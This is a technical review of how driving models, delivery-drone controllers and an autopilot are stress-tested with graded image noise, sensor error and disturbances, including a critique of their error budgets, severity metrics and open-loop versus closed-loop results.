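Here *T* is 64, *p̂* is a planned position and *p* is the recorded position. The model's average error on clean images was 2.00 metres, compared with 6.32 metres for a straight line at the car's current speed.

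Each limit is the largest σ at which the mean error stays within 15% of the clean error. The rule compares two averages without allowing for chance, so a pass has no stated confidence level. The experiment is a full grid, with every clip run at all four noise levels, but its result has the same form as a stepped test's.

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Clean error | Rise allowed | Limit (σ) | 95% interval |
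|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right | 7 | 1.94 m | 0.29 m | 30 | 30–70 |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 0.20 m | 50 | 10–70 |
| Following | 475 | 1.75 m | 0.26 m | 50 | 30–70 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 0.23 m | 70 | 30–70 |
| Right turn | 40 | 3.11 m | 0.47 m | 70 | 50–70 |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 0.37 m | 70 | 50–70 |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 0.32 m | 70 | 50–70 |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that the single limit of 50 for all clips is needlessly strict for the four manoeuvres that reach 70 and possibly too loose for nudging around an obstacle. They found no support for their expectation that complicated scenes would be the most fragile. Their explanation is that traffic lights and crossing cars are large, high-contrast objects that remain visible through heavy speckle, whereas nudging past a parked car depends on seeing a lane edge to within centimetres.

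That is plausible, but the allowances in the fourth column of the table could also explain the result. The rule allows a rise of 0.37 metres at stop signals and only 0.20 in lane keeping, because the clean plans at stop signals were already much worse. *Lost in Fog* found that stop signals degraded more in metres than any other large category, by up to 0.36 under the worst disturbance. Following was second at 0.34, but it exceeded its allowance while stop signals stayed just within theirs. With a flat allowance of 0.30 metres for every manoeuvre, stop signals would probably have failed at 70 as well, so some of their apparent tolerance of noise comes from their larger allowance.

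The meaning of the categories is also somewhat uncertain. The later paper says the manoeuvre labels came from the dataset's metadata, while *Lost in Fog* says they came from the model's explanations of the clean clips. If the second account is right, the "stop signal" group contains the clips where the model's explanation mentioned a signal, and a clip where the explanation left out a red light would be in another group.

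### How firm the limits are

The intervals in the table come from bootstrap resampling. Priyadershi and Frtunikj built a new collection of the same size by drawing clips at random from the original, putting each one back before the next draw. They then recalculated the limits, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The limit stayed at 70 in nearly all of these collections for right turns and in 86.6% for passing, but in fewer than 60% for intersections and stop signals, so it is less reliable for those two.

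Even the right-turn result is weaker than it looks, because it rests on 40 clips in which the average error fell as the noise rose. Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute that fall to the small sample. All seven intervals extend to 70, and the one for lane keeping covers the whole grid, so the data don't show that any two manoeuvres have different limits. For nudging right, the average error rose by 1.13 metres at σ = 70, almost four times the allowance. With seven clips, one or two bad plans could produce that rise, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat the limit of 30 as a pilot finding that needs at least 30 clips to confirm.

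The limits of 70 are also uncertain because the grid ends there. The passing manoeuvre did not fail at any level, so 70 is only a lower limit on its tolerance. Statisticians call such a result *right-censored*, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical trial. Lane keeping failed at 70, so its boundary is somewhere between 50 and 70. The boundaries for lane keeping and passing could be at 69 and 71, or at 51 and 150. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that the four looser manoeuvres could handle at least 40% more noise than the overall limit permits, but this compares the highest levels without a failure (70 and 50), and the distance between the boundaries may be much smaller.

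The model narrowly missed an overall limit of σ = 70. Among the 1,558 clips with one of the seven labels, the mean error at that level was 2.214 metres, five millimetres above the allowance of 2.209. Over all 1,996 clips, the error and the allowance both round to 2.30 metres, and the 95% interval for the error runs from 2.21 to 2.40. At σ = 50 the interval is 2.07 to 2.24, entirely below the allowance. The evidence therefore supports a pass at 50 but is inconclusive at 70. If the mean error at 70 had been half a centimetre lower, the overall limit would also have been 70, and no manoeuvre on this grid could have exceeded it.

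Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that the gap between the overall limit and the looser ones persists with budgets of 10% and 20%, but their averages contradict this for 20%. The allowance would then be 2.40 metres over all clips, so the overall limit would rise to 70, the top of the grid, and the gap would disappear. Another set of runs in *Lost in Fog*, which compares the model with and without its written explanation, gives a different result even at 15%, because both versions pass at σ = 70. With explanations, the error rises from 2.01 metres to 2.23, an increase of 11%. Without them, it rises from 2.31 to 2.53, an increase of less than 10%, and passes even though 2.53 metres is a larger error than the 2.30 that failed in the main experiment.

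Testing more noise levels would help more than analysing these four further. The rise in overall error was 0.07 metres at σ = 30, 0.15 at 50 and 0.30 at 70, so it roughly doubled at each of the last two steps. *Lost in Fog* fits a straight line of 0.0048 metres per unit of σ, but acknowledges that four points are weak support for a linear fit. If the doubling continues, the manoeuvres that passed at 70 could fail just above that level. Tests at 60, 80 and 90 would show whether they do.

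### Tolerance of noise and severity of failure

A limit gives the level at which a system starts to fail and leaves open how badly it fails. For the second question, Priyadershi and Frtunikj turned to the written explanations. In 5,443 of the 15,968 pairs, or 34%, the disturbed run produced a different explanation from the clean one, counting even a single changed word. They treat these pairs as the failures and measure how far the plan moved:

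$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64}\lVert \hat{p}_t^{\,\text{clean}} - \hat{p}_t^{\,\text{disturbed}} \rVert^2}$$

*D* averaged 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 when it changed. These figures are easy to misread because *D* adds up displacement along the whole path. A plan that stays one metre to the side of the clean plan has a *D* of 8 metres. *Lost in Fog* sets its threshold for an unsafe change at 5 metres and describes this as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, but a *D* of 5 metres corresponds to a steady offset of only 0.63 metres.

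Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted the 5,443 distances into bands by fitting a sum of bell curves to them, using a criterion that penalises every extra curve to choose how many. This gave six curves, with averages of 5, 16, 29, 47, 76 and 124 metres. The two highest bands hold about 5% of the changed pairs, and the share varies by manoeuvre. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

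| Manoeuvre | Noise limit (σ) | Explanation changed | Changed pairs in the two worst bands | All pairs in the two worst bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | 70 | 25% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersection | 70 | 36% | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Right turn | 70 | 28% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Passing | 70 | 36% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Following | 50 | 40% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Lane keeping | 50 | 26% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Nudging right | 30 | 39% | 13.6% | 5.4% |

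Stop signals tolerate more noise than lane keeping under the 15% rule, but when the explanation changes, a very large change of plan is about four times as likely for stop signals. The ratio is much the same when pairs with unchanged explanations are included. The figure for nudging right is three pairs out of 22. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that noise rarely hides a traffic light, but that when it does, the model switches between stopping and going, so the two plans end up far apart. Lane keeping goes wrong at lower noise levels and by smaller amounts. They therefore propose that a statement of safe operating conditions give two numbers for each manoeuvre, a noise limit and a share of severe failures.

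The general argument is sound, since a system that fails late can still fail severely, but *D* is a doubtful measure of severity. If the clean plan keeps a car waiting at a stop line and the noisy plan has it pull away at a gentle 1 m/s², *D* is about 75 metres, almost exactly the average of the second-worst band. *D* is the same whether the light is red, when pulling away could be disastrous, or green, when it is harmless. If a car that should stay in its lane instead drifts steadily sideways by 3.5 metres, a full lane's width, over the 6.4 seconds, *D* is only about 16 metres. That falls in the second-mildest band, even if the next lane is full of oncoming traffic. Because *D* is far more sensitive to changes of speed than to sideways drift, lane keeping's 2.9% is not evidence that its failures are mild. Priyadershi and Frtunikj themselves call the top bands a proxy, because they have no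 record of collisions or broken traffic rules.

The two numbers also describe different stressors. The limit comes from the four noise levels alone, while the severity share combines noise with fog and brightness changes, and includes noise at σ = 10, where the average error hardly changed. Fog affected the stop-signal clips especially badly, so some of their 11.8% may not be due to camera noise. The bands also leave out every plan that moved while its explanation stayed the same. *Lost in Fog* reports that the explanation stayed the same for 35% of the plans that moved by more than 5 metres.

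The manoeuvre may not be the best way to divide the clips, because its statistical association with the severity band is weak (0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1). Individual clips differ more clearly. The explanation stayed the same under all eight disturbances in 26.5% of clips and changed under every one in 2.5%. Something about the particular scene seems to matter, and limits set by manoeuvre would not capture it.

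### What a 15% error budget says about safety

The budget limits how much worse the model's plans become on average when noise is added, so a pass is reassuring only if the plans were safe on clean images. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested two successors of the model, Alpamayo 1.5 and 2, on 1,045 clips from the same dataset. It added no noise, but inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into the images at a point the recorded car would have reached within two seconds. In the best case, with Alpamayo 1.5 and a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of the plans ended in a collision. For most inserted pedestrians, the written explanation included slowing or stopping, but the planned braking was too weak. A model that drives into the pedestrian on both clean and noisy images would show no loss of performance under the 15% rule. Because the explanation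 and the path can disagree, a changed explanation may also be an unreliable sign of failure.

A model can also score well without seeing much. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced the camera image of a different driving model, Impromptu-VLA, with random noise. Its average error on recorded drives rose by 3.9%, and removing the image altogether raised it by 7.1%. The model would thus have stayed within a 15% error budget with no image at all, because it also receives the car's speed and recent movements, which predict the next three seconds quite well. In a closed-loop simulator, removing the image cut the safety score by 14.6%. Severe blurring cut it by 31.5%, although it had raised the error on recorded drives by only 2.6%.

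Alpamayo R1 may rely more on its cameras, since it plans 6.4 seconds ahead and the car's past motion is less useful for predicting the fifth second than the first. But it also receives that motion as input. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes an input of 16 past positions covering 1.6 seconds, which the camera noise doesn't affect. Running the 1,996 clips again with blank images would show how the rise without any camera input compares with 15%. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether a rise of 15% is small.

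Because the test was open-loop, the model also never had to recover from its own mistakes, which matters a lot in turns. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) let Alpamayo 1.5 control the car through junctions in three simulators built from real recordings, with no added noise. It completed 66%, 28% and 42% of the turns, while the recorded human drives completed between 88% and 100%. With three other models, rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction made the model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise completed. Right turns had the firmest limit in the noise study, at 70, but these results suggest that a related model often fails to complete turns at a noise level of zero.

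Average displacement error has a poor record of predicting how well a model drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work that found no reliable correlation between it and closed-loop driving scores. A newer open-loop score, which also accounts for collisions and progress, ranked eight driving systems much as a closed-loop benchmark did, though with some reversals. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons why displacement error can mislead, including that it penalises good alternatives to the recorded path. A car that sensibly slows down because its cameras have become unreliable therefore has a higher error. *Lost in Fog* acknowledges that some of the rise in error it measured could reflect such caution.

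Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, counted collisions without a closed-loop simulator by checking whether each planned path would overlap the recorded positions of nearby road users. They used 691 scenes with a hazard on the car's path and varied where glare or dirt appeared in the image. When it covered the hazard, the plans of all three driving models changed, and two of the models kept their speed or sped up. The plans did not change when the same glare or dirt was elsewhere in the image. A limit found with noise spread evenly over the whole frame is therefore little help in predicting how a model will respond to a patch of mud that hides a hazard.

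In a post introducing the first Alpamayo release, NVIDIA called traditional open-loop evaluation "no longer sufficient" for models of this type, and it published a simulation framework alongside the model. *Lost in Fog* names closed-loop testing as a natural next step. A repeat of the study would need to use a current version of the model. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page lists a successor with 34 billion parameters, whose weights the company released in August 2026, and the study does not show that R1's limits carry over to it.

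### Why test from the outside

Priyadershi and Frtunikj give a practical reason for raising noise and watching the output. Driving models of this kind do not output a calibrated uncertainty. R1's explanations include "the lane ahead is clear", worded just as confidently with ruined images as with clean ones. The standard ways of adding an uncertainty estimate need access to the model's weights or further training, and a car maker that buys a model from a supplier may not be able to do either. But it can always feed the model worse images and record the output.

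This is persuasive for a closed commercial model, but R1's weights are public, so testing it from the outside was a choice. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) notes that the released Alpamayo 1.5 attaches no confidence or score to its paths but can generate several for the same scene. The paper collected 16 per frame to see how much they varied. If R1 can also generate several paths, a tester could, even from the outside, treat their spread as a makeshift uncertainty range and apply a coverage criterion to it at each noise level. *Lost in Fog* reports 8 to 15 seconds per plan on one high-end graphics processor, so 16 plans for each of the 1,996 clips would take roughly 70 to 130 hours per noise level.

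## Raising image disturbance in a driving simulator until the car fails

Alpamayo's limits were measured on recorded drives, where a bad plan could not affect the car's motion. PerturbationDrive, a tool Leonhard and colleagues described in March 2026, tests a model while it steers a car in a simulator. It is the closest published match to the stepped severity test in closed loop.

The simulator draws a camera frame. PerturbationDrive intercepts it, disturbs it at the chosen level and passes it to the driving model. The model returns steering and throttle commands, the car moves, and the next frame shows the road from the new position. The disturbance affects only the image, so adding snow doesn't make the road slippery. A snow limit found this way therefore reflects only the effect of snow on the model's vision and leaves out any loss of grip.

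The tool works with three simulators: Udacity, Donkey Car (a digital copy of a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car) and CARLA, which models city streets. At 30 frames per second, it has about 33 milliseconds to disturb each frame. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) measured 96 milliseconds for zoom blur and excluded it. A disturbance that slow would also delay the car's reactions, so the tester couldn't tell whether the blur or the delay had caused a crash.

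The library has 38 static disturbances, including noise, blur, fog, shifted images, false colours and black patches. It also has moving effects, such as droplets sliding down the lens. A third group disturbs the pixels that most affect the network's output. This is useful because Guo and Song found that glare changed driving plans when it covered the hazard, but the default way of finding those pixels requires access to the network's internals.

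In greedy mode, the tool tests one image disturbance at a time on the chosen roads. It starts low and raises the level until the car fails, for example by colliding or leaving its lane, or completes the top level. It then moves on to the next disturbance. On recorded data, where the car can't crash, the tool runs every level.

### A scale set by human judgement

As each static disturbance grew stronger, three assessors independently judged when a person could no longer confidently infer a suitable driving action from the image. Leonhard and colleagues set the disturbance's maximum strength just below the point on which the assessors agreed, and divided the range beneath it into five uniform levels.

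This rules out tests that no driver could pass. If the camera showed only grey, a person would leave the road too, so we would learn little about the network from its failure. It also means that level 5 of fog and level 5 of blur are both close to the worst that a person could drive through. The levels of the moving effects instead run from 80% transparent to fully visible, regardless of what a person could make out behind them.

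The lower levels are harder to interpret. Level 3 fog and level 3 blur are each partway up their own range, but they may not be equally hard for a network or equally common on the road. Matching disturbances by measured image properties doesn't solve the problem. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting people from the air, includes two kinds of haze with nearly identical contrast at every level, yet one detector found 39% of the people in one haze and 6% in the other. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) used two measures of image similarity to set the levels of its sensor disturbances, but at level 5 these were still often harsher than natural disturbances. The paper treats levels as comparable only within one type of disturbance. Comparing levels between tools is even riskier, because benchmarks rarely align their severity scales, as *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image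 Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes.

Five levels may also be too few. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) compared how well people and networks recognise objects over a continuous range of visual change. The gap was wider than earlier work had found, especially for blur, and incomplete coverage of the range could bias the result. If a network fails long before a person would, its boundary lies near the bottom of a scale that ends at the human limit, and only one or two levels may be available to locate it.

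### Failures in two simulators

Leonhard and colleagues don't report which disturbances caused failure at which level. The fullest simulator results come from Lambertenghi and colleagues, who used an earlier version of the tool. They trained DAVE-2, a small neural network that turns a camera image into steering and throttle commands, separately for the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. With clean images, it completed all ten test roads in both, from straight to winding.

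They then ran every disturbance at all five levels on all ten roads, without stopping early, which gave 50 drives per disturbance in each simulator. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. Across the 33 disturbances, counting increased and reduced saturation separately, the car failed 426 of 1,650 drives in Udacity and 244 of 1,650 in Donkey Car. About three-quarters of the Udacity failures were lane departures.

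| Disturbance | Failures in 50 drives, Udacity | Failures in 50 drives, Donkey Car | Highest possible limit, Udacity | Highest possible limit, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted image | 40 | 18 | 1 | 3 |
| False colour | 38 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Snow | 35 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Fog | 23 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Increased saturation | 16 | 27 | 3 | 2 |
| Gaussian noise | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Contrast | 5 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
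| Zigzag lines | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Lambertenghi and colleagues give the results by level only in small bar charts, but the totals put upper bounds on the limits. Each level has ten drives, so 35 failures must involve at least four levels. The lowest of those is level 2 or below, so a greedy test on the same ten roads would record a limit of level 1 at best. The last two columns apply this reasoning to the other totals, and the true limits may be lower than the values shown.

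The most harmful disturbances differed between the simulators. Snow was among the worst in Udacity and nearly harmless in Donkey Car, while the reverse was true of contrast. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the simulators' physics, because Udacity simulates wheel friction and Donkey Car moves the car directly from its inputs. But they also trained a separate network for each simulator, which may account for some of the difference. In either case, a measured limit applies only to the network and simulator tested.

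A greedy test also depends on very few drives. Ten drives without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 26% at 95% confidence, and even that assumes the roads are a random sample, whereas Lambertenghi and colleagues designed them by hand. A single failure can be misleading too. Elastic distortion caused one failure in 50 drives in the Udacity simulator. If that failure came at level 1, a greedy test would set the car's limit for elastic distortion at zero.

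### The same disturbances on a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) report results by level for a real car in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They extended the library and disturbed the live camera images of a Volkswagen Passat, which a network modelled on DAVE-2 steered at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. They reversed the greedy order, starting each disturbance at level 5 and trying a lower level only after a failure, with one drive per level. Of the 41 camera disturbances, 36 were fast enough to run on the car.

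| Highest level passed | Disturbances |
|---|---|
| 1 | Frost, snowflakes |
| 2 | Sun glare, false colour, black patches, JPEG compression, glass blur, object overlays, blended image regions |
| 3 | Splatter |
| 4 | Darkening, smoke, pixelation, posterising, high-pass filter |
| 5 (no failure) | 21 others, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, raindrops and snow |

The library's two versions of snow are at opposite ends of the table. The car completed the route with "snow" at level 5, but it couldn't get started with "snowflakes" at level 2. Saying that the car tolerates level 4 snow would therefore be badly wrong for "snowflakes." In Udacity, "snow" was one of the worst disturbances, so the simulator result did not carry over to this car.

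A second driving system, which detects obstacles with a laser scanner, failed at all three levels of six of the 20 disturbances that ran on the road. Its boundaries for those six therefore lie somewhere below level 1, and the scale was too coarse there to locate them.

### Recorded images against real driving

Lambertenghi and colleagues also applied the camera disturbances to a 128-second recording from the same street and measured how much the steering commands differed from those on clean images. This allows an unusually direct comparison of open-loop and closed-loop testing, because both used the same network and disturbances. The rank correlation between the mean squared change in steering and the failure rate on the road was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. None of the five worst combinations of disturbance and level on the recording was among the five worst on the road.

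Glass blur changed the steering by an average of only 0.23 on this measure, yet the car failed at level 3 with it. Raindrops changed the steering by 0.80, and the car still completed the route at level 5. The high-pass filter and Gaussian noise both changed it by 0.10, but at level 5 the car completed the route with the noise and hit something after 96% of the route with the filter.

One likely reason is that squared error ignores direction. A slight, steady pull to the left adds up until the car hits a parked van, while larger jerks to either side can cancel out. The car finished the drive with histogram equalisation, which spreads out an image's brightness values, even though its steering was the shakiest of any completed drive.

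The 2025 simulator study also has an open-loop part, but it tested a different network, SegFormer, which labels each pixel as road, vehicle and so on. Impulse noise cut SegFormer's accuracy score from 0.66 to 0.41, while DAVE-2 failed only 2 of 100 drives with the same disturbance. The two networks do different jobs, so comparing their results can't show what closing the loop changes.

### What stopping early saves, and what it misses

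The real-car table allows a rough comparison of how many drives each method needs. Running all five levels of the 36 disturbances would take 180 drives. Stepping up and stopping at the first failure would take about 160, assuming that the car also passes every level below its highest pass. Stepping down took about 70. Stepping up saves few drives because most disturbances never made the car fail, so the tester has to run all five levels of each of those. In the Udacity simulator, where failures were more common, a greedy test would have saved at least 270 of the 1,650 drives.

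Stepping down takes fewer drives but is less cautious because, as with bisection, the car gets a separate chance to pass at each harsh level. Suppose a car fails half of its drives at each of levels 3, 4 and 5. With one drive per level, a tester has at most a 50% chance of recording at least one of those levels as safe when stepping up, and an 87.5% chance when stepping down. Stepping down also leaves the milder levels untested after the first pass, so it relies on monotonicity at the levels where the car will spend most of its time.

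A greedy test raises the disturbance level only until the car first fails, so it misses what happens at higher levels. With black patches on the image, the real car understeered in a bend at level 3. At levels 4 and 5, its steering swung so wildly that the drive couldn't begin. A greedy test would have recorded only the understeer. It would also miss any higher level at which the car recovers.

Instead of greedy mode, PerturbationDrive can use an evolutionary search, which creates new tests from the most damaging earlier ones. It varies the number and sharpness of turns in the road and the type and level of disturbance. Unlike adaptive stress testing, it does not consider how likely a failure is. The search needs the disturbance types ranked by harmfulness, so Leonhard and colleagues ordered them by average failure rate over 2,450 combinations of disturbance, level and road. A single ranking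 is questionable because the results for snow and contrast differ so much between Udacity and Donkey Car.

Leonhard and colleagues don't compare the two modes on failures found or simulator time. The default search runs 75 tests in each of 50 generations, or 3,750 runs in total, although they give a maximum of 7,500. At 30 seconds per run, that is between 31 and 63 hours of simulated driving. The full Udacity grid would take about 44 hours if every drive lasted as long as a clean one, and a greedy test would take at most 37. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) allowed only six hours for each search on DAVE-2.

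Comparing failure counts would be unfair anyway, because greedy mode stops using a disturbance as soon as it causes a failure. The search is better suited to finding bad combinations, such as moderate fog on a sharp bend. But it doesn't work through the levels in order on fixed roads, so it can't replace the stepped test for finding a limit.

### Whether retraining moved the limit

Both Lambertenghi studies retrained the network on disturbed images, but neither reports repeating the five-level test afterwards. Instead, they tested the retrained network in bad weather, where it did much better.

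In the Udacity simulator, Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the disturbances on two new roads while a conventional controller recorded the correct steering and throttle. They trained DAVE-2 further on these drives, then tested it in the simulator's own weather. They describe 15 test roads, but their percentages fit 14. Assuming 14 roads, the number completed rose from 2 to 8 in fog, from 5 to 11 in snow and from 6 to 11 in rain. It also rose from 9 to 11 in clear weather, so some of the gain may come from the extra driving data. Training another copy on clean images from the same two roads would have shown how much.

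The real-car experiment largely avoids this problem, because Lambertenghi and colleagues added disturbed copies of the existing training images but no data from new drives. The original network completed 1 of 12 drives in tests with wet ground, mud on the windscreen, sun glare and raindrops, while the retrained network completed all 12. Both completed all three drives in ordinary conditions. Training and testing used the same street, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

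Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, found a narrower benefit in a larger driving model. Training it on images with one strength of blur and one of darkening reduced the average drop in its driving score under those two disturbances from 2.20 to 0.38 points out of 100. They also tested three disturbances that were not used in training. Nearly all the improvement was under motion blur, which is similar to the blur used in training, and the model improved little under JPEG compression or noise. Fu and colleagues report that training on a broader set of disturbances extends the benefit to more types, which may be why the much larger PerturbationDrive library helped in real weather.

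If a network tolerates more blur after training on blurred images, that is weak evidence that it will tolerate more fog or glare. A tester who plans to retrain the network should keep some disturbances out of the training set and use them in the next stepped test.

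## Sensor error and delay: delivery drones, a flight controller and a collision monitor

Blur and fog make a camera image harder to read, while position errors and delays give the controller a clear reading that is wrong or out of date. Testers can grade these errors and delays in metres and milliseconds, which makes the resulting limits easier to compare with real conditions than limits for blur or fog graded from 1 to 5.

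### Delivery drones with false positions

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones per episode on crossing and merging routes. Each drone broadcasts its position. Once a second, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning outputs a command for each drone to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Zongo and Wei count a near mid-air collision whenever two drones pass within 100 metres of each other.

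The stressor is error in the satellite positions. Each drone observes

$$o = (1-R)\,s + R\,\xi$$

where *s* is the true state of the traffic, *ξ* is a false one, and *R* is the severity. The false state can differ from the truth by up to 60 metres on each axis and 2 m/s in speed, so a position can be wrong by up to 60*R* metres per axis. Zongo and Wei raised *R* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and ran 100 episodes for each configuration. They chose the false state that best hides danger, for example by making approaching drones look further apart. An AST search would also ask how likely the error is, which this method ignores.

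Reflections from buildings shift GPS position readings by 10 to 60 metres in city streets, according to Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*. This corresponds to *R* from 0.17 to 1. Most of the scale therefore represents errors of realistic size, although ordinary reflections don't systematically hide the nearest drone.

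Zongo and Wei compared two ways to protect the drones. Both assume a maximum severity, because the true *R* is unknown during flight. Both then work out the most dangerous traffic that fits the reported positions by moving each pair of drones towards each other by the assumed error.

The *action filter* lets the network see the reported positions, then checks its command against this worst case. The check uses a safety score

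$$h = d^2 - 100^2 - \alpha\,d\,c$$

where *d* is the distance between two drones, *c* is the speed at which they are closing, and *α* is a weight in seconds. A command passes if the score one second later would be at least 80% of its present value. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest command that passes. The *observation filter* instead shows the network the worst-case positions and leaves its command alone.

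In these simulations, the action filter made no measurable difference to near-collisions at any assumed maximum error. When it assumed the full 60 metres and the true error was small, it overrode nearly every command without making the drones safer. According to Zongo and Wei, this is because the filter looks one second ahead, while the network has learned manoeuvres that take many seconds, and replacing single commands breaks them up. They note that the filter offers a formal guarantee about each command, which a safety case might need. The guarantee holds only if the true error stays within the assumed maximum.

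The observation filter worked much better. Averaged over all severities, it cut near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode when it assumed a maximum *R* of 0.7, or 42 metres.

| *R* | Largest error per axis | Near-collisions per episode, no filter | Near-collisions per episode, observation filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 21 m | 0.19 | 0.01 |
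| 0.50 | 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |

When positions are accurate, the filter appears to do harm. It treats each drone as 42 metres closer to the other, so two drones 184 metres apart can look only 100 metres apart, and the network brakes for traffic that is no threat. The evidence is weak: there were 8 near-collisions with the filter and 2 without it, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

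When the true error exceeds the assumed maximum, the effect depends on how large the difference is. At *R* = 1, two drones that are 90 metres apart can appear to be 210 metres apart. A filter built for 0.7 subtracts 84 metres from the apparent distance, leaving 126, which is close enough for the network to react. A filter built for 0.1 subtracts only 12 metres. In the simulations, the filter built for 0.7 still prevented most near-collisions at *R* = 1, while the one built for 0.1 gave little protection at *R* = 0.25 and above.

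Zongo and Wei set no pass-or-fail criterion, so their 21 levels give a curve without a boundary. If the criterion were at most 0.05 near-collisions per episode, the unfiltered drones' boundary would be somewhere below 15 metres of error, based on the table. The filtered drones would fail at *R* = 0, and a stepped test would stop there without reaching the levels at which they do well. A criterion that strict would also need more episodes, because two near-collisions in 100 episodes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.063.

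Two studies define the severity scale *R* differently, so a limit on one scale can't be converted into a limit on the other. Zongo and colleagues trained a network to cope with false positions and report near-zero collision rates up to an *R* of 35%, where *R* is the probability that an observation is false. In the filter study, an *R* of 0.35 means that every observation may be wrong by up to 21 metres.

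### Noise in an autopilot, with four requirements

A test that records only one outcome can miss the order in which a system's abilities fail. Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026) checked four requirements at each noise level in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*. ROSACE is an open-source model of an airliner's autopilot that researchers use as a benchmark. In the test, the aircraft is cruising at 10,000 metres when the autopilot receives a command to climb at 2.5 m/s.

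The severity scale is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where lower is harsher. Bozzano and colleagues started at 35 dB, which they treat as normal operation, and lowered the ratio through 25, 15 and 5 to about 0 dB. Each 10 dB drop multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by about 3.2. For the vertical-speed sensor, the standard deviation is 0.13 m/s at 35 dB, 0.41 m/s at 25 dB and 7.3 m/s at 0 dB.

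| Requirement | Rule for vertical speed | 35 dB | 25 dB | 15 dB and harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling time | Within 0.125 m/s of the target after at most 10 s, and stays there | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Steady-state error | Within 0.125 m/s of the target once the settling period is over | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Overshoot | Never more than 0.25 m/s beyond the target | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Rise time | Goes from 10% to 90% of the target in at most 6 s | Pass | Pass | Pass |

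The settling time and steady-state error requirements fail first, at 25 dB. They are nearly one requirement here, because an aircraft that settles in time automatically meets the steady-state rule. The test locates a boundary between 35 and 25 dB, but the last passing level, 35 dB, is the normal noise level, so the test shows no margin beyond normal operation. The autopilot might tolerate three times the usual noise or hardly any more than usual, and finding out would require testing a few levels between 35 and 25 dB.

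Rise time is a poor guide to noise tolerance. The aircraft passes the rise-time check even at 0 dB, where the noise is nearly three times as large as the autopilot's target climb rate. Bozzano and colleagues explain that the noisy oscillations carry the vertical speed past the 90% mark early. A tester who checked only rise time would conclude that noise is harmless.

Noise on the airspeed sensor alone also broke the settling requirement at 25 dB, although the autopilot controls airspeed and vertical speed almost independently. Bozzano and colleagues define each noise level relative to the largest value a sensor can read, so 25 dB means an error of about 16 m/s in airspeed but only 0.41 m/s in vertical speed, which may explain the failure.

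The requirements failed in a different order when a sensor's reading faded steadily towards zero. The settling time requirement failed even at the slowest rate of fading, the rise time requirement failed at the faster rate, and the overshoot requirement never failed. The boundary for fading therefore lies below the slowest rate tested.

Bozzano and colleagues also gave the aircraft three copies of each sensor, with a voter that ignores one reading if the other two agree. With one noisy copy per group at 25 dB, the aircraft met all four requirements. If all three copies were noisy and the voter averaged them, the noise would fall by about 4.8 dB, equivalent to a single sensor at 29.8 dB. That level is inside the untested gap, so we can't tell from the published results whether the aircraft would pass.

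### What the formal check adds

Bozzano and colleagues checked the noise levels in two ways. In the first, they simulated flights and examined the recordings with monitors they had built by hand or with formulas checked afterwards. In the second, they wrote each requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. The settling requirement becomes

$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\;\Box\;\bigl(\,|v - v_{\text{target}}| \le 0.125\,\bigr)$$

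The formula is true if the error is 0.125 m/s or less from some moment in the first 10 seconds onward. A model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a simplified model, then produced a set of scenarios that provably covers every combination of faults and levels the tester asked for. The software simulated each scenario with the full aircraft model and applied the formula to the result.

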